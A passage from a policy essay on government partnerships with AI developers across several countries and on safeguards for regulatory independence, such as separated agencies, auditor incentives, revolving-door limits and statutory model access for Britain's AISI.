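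Japan had reasons besides the American companies for choosing a law without fines. Its government thought the country was behind in developing and using AI, and wanted a law that would encourage people to adopt it. Japanese regulators also often rely on guidance, which companies follow without a formal order because a public rebuke can damage their reputations. In June 2023 the privacy regulator warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive personal data without people's consent, and said it might take further action. A law without fines may therefore restrain a company more in Japan than in Britain. But it would restrain a foreign developer less if the developer cared little about its reputation in Japan or had to obey a conflicting American order.

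### Canada loses its bill before it signs

Canada came closest to a law with large penalties. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, as part of a wider privacy bill. Companies responsible for "high-impact" systems would have had to assess and reduce the risk of harm or biased results, and ministers later proposed duties for general-purpose models. For the most serious offences, fines could have reached C$25 million or 5% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

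The bill lapsed on 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister and ended the session of parliament. It was already in trouble. Opponents complained that it left too much for ministers to decide later, and the committee examining it had moved slowly. Canada had no major partnership with a frontier developer at that point, so a partnership did not cause the bill to fail.

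Canada's partnership with Cohere might have helped discourage the government from reviving its lapsed AI bill. Mark Carney's government appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, and Solomon said he would put less emphasis on regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI. In August he signed a memorandum with Cohere, a Canadian company, on using AI in government and building up the national industry. Solomon had announced his priorities before he signed. The partnership also differs from Britain's because Cohere is based in Toronto. A government that wants to protect a national champion may regulate lightly for its sake, even if it doesn't depend on American firms.

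Canada's treatment of OpenAI changed after an attacker killed several people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier over violent content but had not told the police. When this emerged, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned the company's representatives to Ottawa and said that all options were open, including legislation. OpenAI promised to report such cases more readily and to set up a direct contact with the Canadian police.

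As in the Australian incident, OpenAI knew something that a government would have wanted to know, and decided for itself whether and when to pass it on. The decision was harder in Canada, because reporting every violent conversation would send the police many false alarms and expose innocent users. In both countries, ministers had more power over the company when the public was angry with it. But voluntary promises made under such pressure may weaken when attention moves elsewhere.

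### The European Union has powers to use

The European Union can compel developers to do things that Britain can only request. Its AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

The Commission can demand documents from a provider and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the model and its source code if needed. It can then order the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater, including for refusing access to the model.

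The EU also cooperates with the companies it regulates. In 2025 most leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet the Act's requirements. Signing makes it easier for a company to show that it complies. Meta refused to sign but has the same duties under the Act. This arrangement is quite close to what Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite recommended, because officials can negotiate with companies and still penalize them if negotiation fails.

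Some EU governments have their own partnerships with AI companies. Greece, for example, signed a memorandum with OpenAI on education and start-ups in September 2025. But the European Commission enforces the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models for the whole EU, so Greece could not protect its partnership by declining to enforce them against OpenAI. It could still press the Commission to enforce them leniently, or vote to weaken the Act.

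Formal powers also haven't freed the EU from pressure to regulate less. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, after complaints from European companies and governments as well as from Washington. It did not propose to postpone the duties for general-purpose models. Formal powers don't guarantee that a regulator learns about new models early, either. Britain's AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026, when Anthropic had not put the model on sale and the Commission could not yet enforce its rights of access.

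It is too soon to judge how the Commission will use its powers, because it has had them for only a few months and a serious case could easily take more than a year. National privacy regulators have acted sooner. In December 2024, Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million over its handling of personal data, and OpenAI challenged the decision in court.

### What so few cases can show

The table shows the five records. The last column includes action under privacy law because few of these places had AI rules to enforce.

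| Place | Agreements with AI developers | Binding rules beforehand | What happened afterwards | Action against a developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Anthropic and Microsoft, April 2026; South Australia with OpenAI, August 2026 | Guardrails proposed in 2024 and dropped in December 2025 | Ministers promised duties, a regulator and penalties in November 2026, with no draft law | Public criticism of OpenAI; the promised penalties don't exist yet |
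| South Korea | OpenAI, October 2025 | AI Basic Act passed in December 2024 | The Act took effect in January 2026, with no fines for at least a year | Small privacy fine for OpenAI in 2023 |
| Japan | OpenAI and Anthropic, October 2025 | Promotion law without fines passed in May 2025 | A national AI plan in December 2025, also without fines | Privacy warning to OpenAI in 2023 |
| Canada | Cohere, August 2025 | Bill with large fines lapsed in January 2025 | Ministers pressed OpenAI over its dealings with police in 2026 | Privacy investigation of OpenAI opened in 2023 |
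| European Union | Code of practice under the AI Act, 2025 | AI Act adopted in 2024 | The Commission gained enforcement powers in August 2026 | Italian privacy fine for OpenAI in December 2024 |

No government in these cases visibly abandoned binding rules after signing with a developer. This counts against the simplest version of the critics' claim, that signing an agreement makes a government retreat from regulation. But the date of a signature is a poor guide to when a company's influence began. An Australian minister met Anthropic in August 2025, almost four months before the government dropped the guardrails and almost eight before it signed the memorandum. If the hope of investment influences a government more than a signed agreement does, it could have affected the December decision before the memorandum was signed.

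As in Britain, a government's preference for light rules could explain both its partnership and its lack of a law, so comparing that government with the EU would mostly show that the two wanted different things from the start. South Korea is the most useful case because it had chosen binding rules before it signed a partnership, and it kept its Act afterward. But the Act's fines were so small that OpenAI had little reason to fight them.

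The small number of cases is itself a problem. Three of the four countries had weakened or lost their plans for binding rules by 2025. If each had an even chance of doing so regardless of its dealings with companies, three or more would still do so about 31% of the time. The real uncertainty is greater, because the four decisions weren't independent.

A government might regulate OpenAI lightly because it fears American tariffs, whether or not it has signed anything with the company. In June 2025 Canada cancelled its digital services tax after Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it. In August he threatened extra tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American technology companies. The United States signed technology pacts with Japan and South Korea in October that resembled its deal with Britain, and in November South Korea promised that its rules for online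 platforms would not discriminate against American firms. In December the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had overseen technology rules, from entering the country.

Canada is the clearest example here of a government changing course after a threat, but the threat came from another government rather than a company, and it concerned tax rather than safety.

A government's history with technology companies also matters. Australia had challenged them before, and since December 2025 it has enforced a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. Its promise to regulate frontier AI may owe as much to this history as to the Medicare incident. A government with less experience of challenging technology companies might have accepted OpenAI's apology and asked only for a better contact channel.

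The enforcement record is hard to interpret too. Privacy regulators in South Korea, Japan, Canada and Italy all began their actions against OpenAI when their governments had no agreements with AI companies. This could mean that later partnerships discouraged enforcement, but many of these actions followed the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, when regulators were facing a new product with obvious problems. The privacy regulators were also separate from the ministries that later signed agreements, so they had less to lose by offending a partner.

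Australia's coming bill should provide better evidence than these earlier cases. The government has published a list of proposed duties, has partnerships with two developers that the law would probably cover, and wants investment from the industry. If the government drops independent evaluation or rapid reporting from the draft after those companies object, and nothing else explains the change better, critics will have the kind of example they have lacked so far. If it keeps both duties, with penalties large enough to influence the companies, it will be hard to argue that signing a partnership prevents a government from regulating its partners.

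## Which safeguards keep a government independent of the companies it works with?

Australia plans to separate enforcement of its AI law from the department that seeks AI investment. Governments have tried the same separation in older industries, and have also changed who pays inspectors, what officials may publish and where they may work after leaving government. There is good evidence for a few of these safeguards but little for others.

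### Separating promotion from regulation

In 1954 Congress passed a law that opened nuclear power to private companies and required the US Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage the industry and to regulate its safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later took over the safety work. NRC's *History* describes the earlier commission's aim as protecting the public without imposing excessive requirements that would inhibit the industry's growth.

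During the 1960s, critics complained that the US Atomic Energy Commission's rules on radiation, reactor safety and the siting of plants were too weak. By 1974, supporters of nuclear power also wanted separate agencies to promote and regulate it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). That October, President Gerald Ford signed a law that split the Atomic Energy Commission in two. The NRC took over regulation, and a research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy took over the rest (Wellock and Boyle, 2025).

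Separation is meant to stop an agency from going easy on an industry because it counts the industry's growth as its own success. But old habits can survive a reorganisation. The NRC inherited the old commission's regulatory staff, and the presidential commission that investigated the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced how the NRC regulated. Promotion can also return by law, as in 2024, when Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

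The Interior Department's Minerals Management Service, created in 1982, is a second example. It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the revenue and oversaw safety on the rigs. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and caused the largest oil spill in American history. The presidential commission on the spill wrote that the agency had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" (quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*). Bob Graham, the commission's co-chairman, said the conflict had "consistently led to revenue trumping safety" (quoted in ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*).

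The agency's staff had also been too close to the industry. Associated Press (2026) cites a 2008 inspector general's report that found employees had accepted gifts from energy companies and had sex with the companies' staff. Those employees mostly worked in an office that sold the government's share of oil and gas, so the scandal is weaker evidence about the rig inspectors than critics often suppose.

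The US Interior Department broke up the Minerals Management Service within weeks of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion. Bob Graham and William Reilly, who co-chaired the national commission on the spill, objected that the new divisions still reported to the same senior official. In 2011 the department put leasing and safety in separate bureaus, while a third office collected the revenue.

On 10 July 2026 the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, merged the leasing and safety bureaus again. In the order, the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, he kept revenue collection separate and argued that the root causes of the Deepwater Horizon disaster were mainly companies' operational failures, not the old agency's structure. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP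 and two contractors, but it also called for "fundamental reform" to give regulators political autonomy and technical expertise.

Burgum's merger may save money on duplicate managers and computer systems. It also puts safety staff under a director whose bureau is meant to advance the administration's "energy dominance". Juliette Kayyem, who directed the national response to the spill, said that when one body handles both licensing and safety, "the push to focus on the licensing starts to overwhelm" (E&E News' *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*). Democratic lawmakers have asked Congress's audit office to investigate. They say the administration also wants to cut the two bureaus' staff by a combined 20% (Office of Rep. Huffman's *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*).

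The two cases suggest that a separation lasts longer when the legislature makes it. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, and the two halves have stayed apart for over 50 years. An interior secretary split the offshore agency by order, and a later secretary reversed most of that split, also by order. Neither case proves that separation prevents accidents, because nobody can observe how the same industry would have done under the old arrangement.

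AISI has no statutory protection. Burnham moved it to the Cabinet Office without an Act of Parliament, and his successor could move it to the business department. A law could make AISI a separate body, give its director a fixed term and set its budget for several years at a time. The minister who negotiates data centre deals would then have no say over its findings.

Separation removes the conflict from an official's own job but does not reduce the government's structural dependence. Ministers would still want the data centres, and somebody in the Cabinet would still have to weigh safety against investment. But the Cabinet would hear the safety case from people with no investment to protect. Even then, a new British AI regulator might acquire a mild dual mandate by default, since a 2015 law lets ministers require regulators to consider economic growth in their work.

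### When the company does the checking

An independent regulator may still lack the staff to check everything. For decades, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let engineers employed by aircraft manufacturers carry out some checks on its behalf. These engineers once reported to the FAA, but under an arrangement that Boeing joined in 2009, the company's managers chose and supervised them.

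Boeing was then developing the 737 MAX, an update of its best-selling airliner, and added software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down automatically. Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in a simulator, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required such training. In 2016 Boeing gave MCAS much more power over the plane. The FAA officials who decided on training did not know this, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

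MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty readings led it to force down a Lion Air plane in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines plane in March 2019, killing 346 people. A US House committee found that Boeing had withheld important information and some of the employees who acted for the FAA had known of problems but not reported them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of such employees who responded reported possible undue pressure.

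Better information alone would not have prevented the FAA's failure on the Boeing 737 MAX, which was partly a failure of enforcement against a company it had worked with closely for many years. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the plane could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

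Congress tightened the FAA's delegation system in 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual engineers who act for it, and companies face penalties for interfering with them. Manufacturers also have to disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. Congress did not end delegation, because the FAA would have needed far more engineers to do the work itself.

AI developers already run most of the tests on their own models and decide what the results mean. A British law would probably have to leave much of this testing with them, since AISI could not repeat it all. The 737 MAX shows that officials should still choose the most important tests and have the skill to repeat them. A developer should also have to tell officials when it changes a model after a test, as Boeing changed the plane's MCAS flight-control software. These requirements would make it harder for a company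 to control what officials know, but officials would still have to act on what they learn.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Governments can also rely on private auditors, but the audited companies usually choose and pay them, so an auditor who reports too many faults may lose the client. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

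Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat had been required to hire an auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator. The regulator certified auditors and could decertify them for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while an audit cost roughly 40,000 to carry out at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

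The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to new rules for two years.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
| Payment | The plant pays a price it negotiates | A central fund pays a flat 45,000 rupees |
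| Re-checks | None that auditors expect | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Under the ordinary system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report false compliance, which cut the share to about 6%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the result seems to come from the change in incentives rather than from better auditors.

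The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and most came from the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

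The size of this effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the ordinary system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the fall was about half as large, though they had good reason to think the extreme readings were genuine. They also couldn't say how much each part of the reform contributed, because they introduced all the parts together. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

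The Gujarat experiment is the strongest evidence for any safeguard here, because random assignment rules out most other explanations. It supports taking away a company's power to reward lenient evaluators. AI developers don't pay AISI's salaries, but they decide whether it gets access to their next model, which gives them a power similar to the one a Gujarat plant had over its auditor.

The lesson applies more directly to Britain's private AI assurance firms. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the national accreditation service could certify firms that meet requirements AISI helps to set. Certification alone may do little, since Gujarat's auditors were certified too. A stricter system would charge developers a levy, assign certified evaluators at random and have AISI repeat some of their tests. British financial regulators can already appoint an outside expert to examine a bank and make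 the bank pay.

Re-checks need serious penalties behind them. Suppose a false report is worth £1 million to an evaluator, AISI repeats a fifth of the tests, and a repeat always exposes a lie. Lying would still be profitable on average unless the penalty were more than £5 million. The Gujarat regulator could even order a plant's electricity to be cut off, whereas an honest report on a dangerous AI model would currently go to a government with no power to stop the model's release.

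An AI model's abilities are also harder to measure than water pollution. Two competent technicians who test the same water sample should get similar readings. If one evaluator gets a model to break into a network and another doesn't, the second may be dishonest or just less skilled at prompting. There are also few qualified evaluators, so random assignment might often mean choosing between two or three firms.

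### Jobs after government

Lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, often leave for law firms that defend companies against it. Critics fear that before leaving, they go easy on those firms' clients. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) examined 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms.

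The researchers judged how tough each lawyer had been by the damages the SEC collected, whether prosecutors also brought a criminal case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. In cases that included damages, lawyers who later joined private firms had obtained larger amounts, and they were no softer on the other two measures. Those who joined firms with a lot of SEC work had been tougher on all three. Compared with lawyers who joined a firm with a typical amount of SEC work, those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile had obtained 28% higher damages. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to include charges against the chief executive.

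SEC lawyers can show their skill by handling tough cases well, so the hope of a better job may encourage effort when law firms want expertise in enforcement. But if a firm mainly wants a new employee's contacts, the same hope could encourage leniency. deHaan and colleagues also found some signs of this. Enforcement was weaker on some measures among lawyers based in Washington, where they are close to senior officials, and among those who joined firms with many former SEC staff.

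These results count against the simple claim that the revolving door weakens enforcement, but they cover only part of the SEC's work. The researchers studied cases that the SEC had already decided to bring, so their data would not show a lawyer quietly dropping an investigation. They also did not study rule-making or the agency's leaders. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, told The New York Times (*Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*) that his group had found contacts between current and former staff long before litigation. POGO's *Revolving Regulators* points to cases, including one involving the bank Bear Stearns, in which the SEC's inspector general thought the revolving door had helped to stave off action. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) calls the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

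Limits on officials taking jobs at AI companies should depend on why a company would want to hire them. An AISI researcher can impress a developer by breaking its safeguards, which is also what the public wants. A minister or senior official who decides whether to introduce a bill mostly offers a company contacts and inside knowledge. It would make sense to make ministers and senior policy officials wait a long time before working for a developer, and technical staff a short time. A long ban on researchers would make recruitment harder for AISI, which already pays far less than the companies.

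The rules for former officials also need to cover advice. When the SEC's enforcement chief joined a law firm, he could not appear before the agency for a year but could still advise colleagues behind the scenes, according to POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*. A former British minister could help a developer as much by explaining which officials to approach as by contacting them.

### A legal right to examine models

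A statutory power to access models would weaken a developer's threat to withhold one. It would also let ministers propose other rules without worrying that AISI would lose access to models.

The design matters more than the existence of the power. A law that merely required developers to "cooperate" with AISI would leave them much of the control they have now. A stronger law would:

- make a developer notify AISI before it releases a very capable model or uses one widely inside the company;
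- let AISI choose which version to test, including one without safeguards, and ask how the company trained it;
- guarantee enough time and computing power for the tests;
- set penalties for refusal, delay or false answers;
- protect trade secrets, for instance by letting AISI work at a secure site that the company provides.

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 is a precedent. It lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, demand information from online platforms and fine a company that fails to comply up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Senior managers can be prosecuted.

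Parliament would have to decide how much detail to put in the law. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper written with people from industry, universities and civil society, recommended leaving matters such as capability thresholds and model access to expert bodies because the technology changes quickly. This is sensible for particular tests, which could be out of date within months. But if ministers could also decide later whether access was compulsory, companies could lobby them with much less public attention than a bill receives. Parliament could put the right of access and the penalties in the Act and leave the technical details to AISI.

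Investigators can sometimes get evidence without the legal power to demand it. The Deepwater Horizon commission lacked that power, so its chief counsel had to persuade the companies involved to help. He learned a great deal, though the commission acknowledged that the lack of legal power had complicated his work. Those companies were under intense public pressure after a disaster, whereas a developer with an apparently safe new model has less reason to open its records.

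### Freedom to publish

Access does little for the public if the company or a minister can suppress what the testers find. In the late 1980s, for example, the maker of the thyroid drug Synthroid paid Betty Dong, a researcher at the University of California, to compare it with cheaper versions. She found them equivalent, but her contract let the company veto publication. The company blocked the paper in 1995, shortly before a leading medical journal was due to print it, and the results did not appear until 1997.

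A law could give AISI's directors the right to publish their findings once the company has had a fixed period to repair faults. The company and ministers could ask the directors to remove trade secrets or instructions that would help criminals, but could not change the conclusions. If AISI removed something important for security reasons, it could give the full version to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members already see secret material.

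AISI could also, without revealing anything dangerous, publish a regular list of the models it had tested, how long it had for each, and any it had requested but not received. With such a list, MPs would have known in September 2026 which models AISI was missing before journalists told them. The list would also make it harder for officials to soften a report to keep their access, because outsiders could at least see when a long test had produced an unusually short report.

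### Disclosure of agreements and meetings

Publishing the detailed testing agreements would show whether a company can edit AISI's reports or cut a test short. Britain's statutory register of lobbyists covers consultants who lobby for clients but not a company's own staff, so an OpenAI employee who lobbies ministers does not have to register. Government records would reveal more of this lobbying if they named everyone at a meeting, including officials below ministerial rank, and showed whether they had discussed a planned law.

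Birhane and colleagues point to campaigns over tobacco, medicines and oil, in which reformers sought binding rules for contact between government and industry. The rules for tobacco are the strictest. A World Health Organization treaty requires governments to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry's interests, and under its guidelines, officials should meet companies only when strictly necessary. Officials who oversee AI couldn't limit contact this much, because only the developer can explain how it trained a model, whereas a health ministry can learn what cigarettes do without asking the manufacturer. They could still hold necessary meetings in the open, as the tobacco guidelines recommend.

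Disclosing meetings and contracts is inexpensive, but it works only if somebody reads the records and can act on them. It can expose lobbying or an awkward contract, but not a minister's private fear of losing a data centre.

### A seat for a public-interest group

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, whose theory of cooperative regulation relies on tough penalties in the background, thought officials and companies needed a third party to watch them. They called this tripartism. A public-interest group would see all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and have the same right as the regulator to take the company to court.

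A company that wanted leniency would then have to win over the group as well as the officials. If the regulator ignored a serious fault, the group could expose it or sue. Ayres and Braithwaite knew that a company might capture the group too, so they wanted rival groups to be able to compete for its place. They also recognised that an overzealous group might punish companies for honest mistakes, which would ruin the cooperation it was supposed to protect.

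British workplaces have had a limited version since the 1970s. Trade unions can appoint safety representatives, who may inspect the workplace and receive information from government inspectors. In a 1995 study, the economists Barry Reilly, Pierella Paci and Peter Holl found fewer injuries at factories where unions chose the worker members of joint safety committees than at factories where management handled safety alone. The factories may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. Workers also see the dangers every day, unlike a campaign group outside an AI company.

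Giving a campaign group full access to AISI's information would be hard with frontier AI, because AISI can't share instructions for getting past a model's protections against biological weapons. It could give everything to a few security-cleared members and tell the wider group whether the company had allowed enough time for testing, which faults it had fixed and which it had disputed. Choosing the group would also be difficult, since ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence and others care more about jobs or discrimination. Two or three groups with fixed terms would represent the public better than one permanent group.

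### Should AISI become a regulator?

Most of these safeguards would work whether AISI became a regulator or stayed a research body. According to press reports in 2024, the government's planned bill would have made companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turned AISI into an arm's-length body. In its paper, the Tony Blair Institute supported independence for AISI but argued that it "should not become a regulator", because that would undermine AISI's trusted position with industry. The Tony Blair Institute has received large donations from the foundation of Larry Ellison, whose company Oracle supplies data centres to OpenAI, though this doesn't make its argument wrong.

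Some evidence for separating research from enforcement comes from aviation. In 1975 the FAA asked pilots and air traffic controllers to report mistakes and near misses. It soon concluded that people would report more readily to an agency that couldn't take away their licences. Since 1976 NASA has collected the reports and removed the names before sharing the findings. An AI developer might similarly tell a research body about an embarrassing failure that it would hide from a regulator or disclose only as far as the law required.

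Regulatory powers would also worsen the conflict of interest that AISI already has when it evaluates safeguards it helped repair. AISI might hesitate to fail a model that its staff had spent months improving, and a company whose model failed could complain that it had followed AISI's suggestions.

The main argument for making Britain's AISI a regulator is that it already has unusually good AI testers. A new regulator would have to compete with AISI and the companies for the same few people, and might end up relying on developers to explain their own models. The Deepwater Horizon commission's co-chairman said offshore regulators were "consistently outmatched" by the companies they oversaw, and the commission wanted the safety office to pay enough to attract better technical staff, according to KUNC's *Oil Spill Commission Regulators Were Outmatched* (2011). A single body for testing and regulation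 could also act faster, because the people who found a dangerous fault could order the company to fix it.

Companies' reluctance to share is also a weaker objection to a statutory access power than it first appears, because developers can already refuse AISI anything. With that power, AISI would be sure of getting what the law required, even if companies volunteered less beyond that. NASA's scheme works alongside an FAA that can punish airlines and pilots, so it doesn't support having no enforcer at all.

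A research body can have legal powers without being a regulator. America's National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes and can compel companies to produce evidence, but it can't fine them or ground their planes. It publishes its findings and recommendations, and the aviation regulator, the FAA, decides whether to act on them. Congress made the board fully independent of the transport department in 1974 because it might have to criticise the department's agencies. British air accident investigators have similar powers and are also separate from the aviation regulator.

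This arrangement would suit AISI better than becoming a regulator. AISI would have the right to examine models and publish its findings, while a separate regulator would set duties and impose penalties, much as Australia proposes. Developers could keep talking to AISI's researchers fairly freely, and AISI would not have to punish companies it had advised. Britain has a small precedent in health care, where the National Data Guardian, which has statutory independence, advises on the use of patients' information and the Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law. The Tony Blair Institute paper recommends this model and warns that an earlier government body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, became less effective because it never got the independence it was promised.

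The hardest part would be deciding what AISI must tell the regulator. Companies would treat AISI's researchers as inspectors if they had to report everything, but if AISI could keep a serious danger to itself, the regulator might learn of it only after an accident. The law could require AISI to report any fault that threatened lives or essential services, and bar the regulator from fining a company solely for a problem it had promptly disclosed. The regulator could still order a repair or block a release.

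The regulator would also need enough experts of its own to understand AISI's reports and to disagree with them. With only lawyers and policy officials, it would probably have to accept whatever AISI or the developer told it. AISI could lend it staff at first, on condition that they did not rule on models they had helped to improve.
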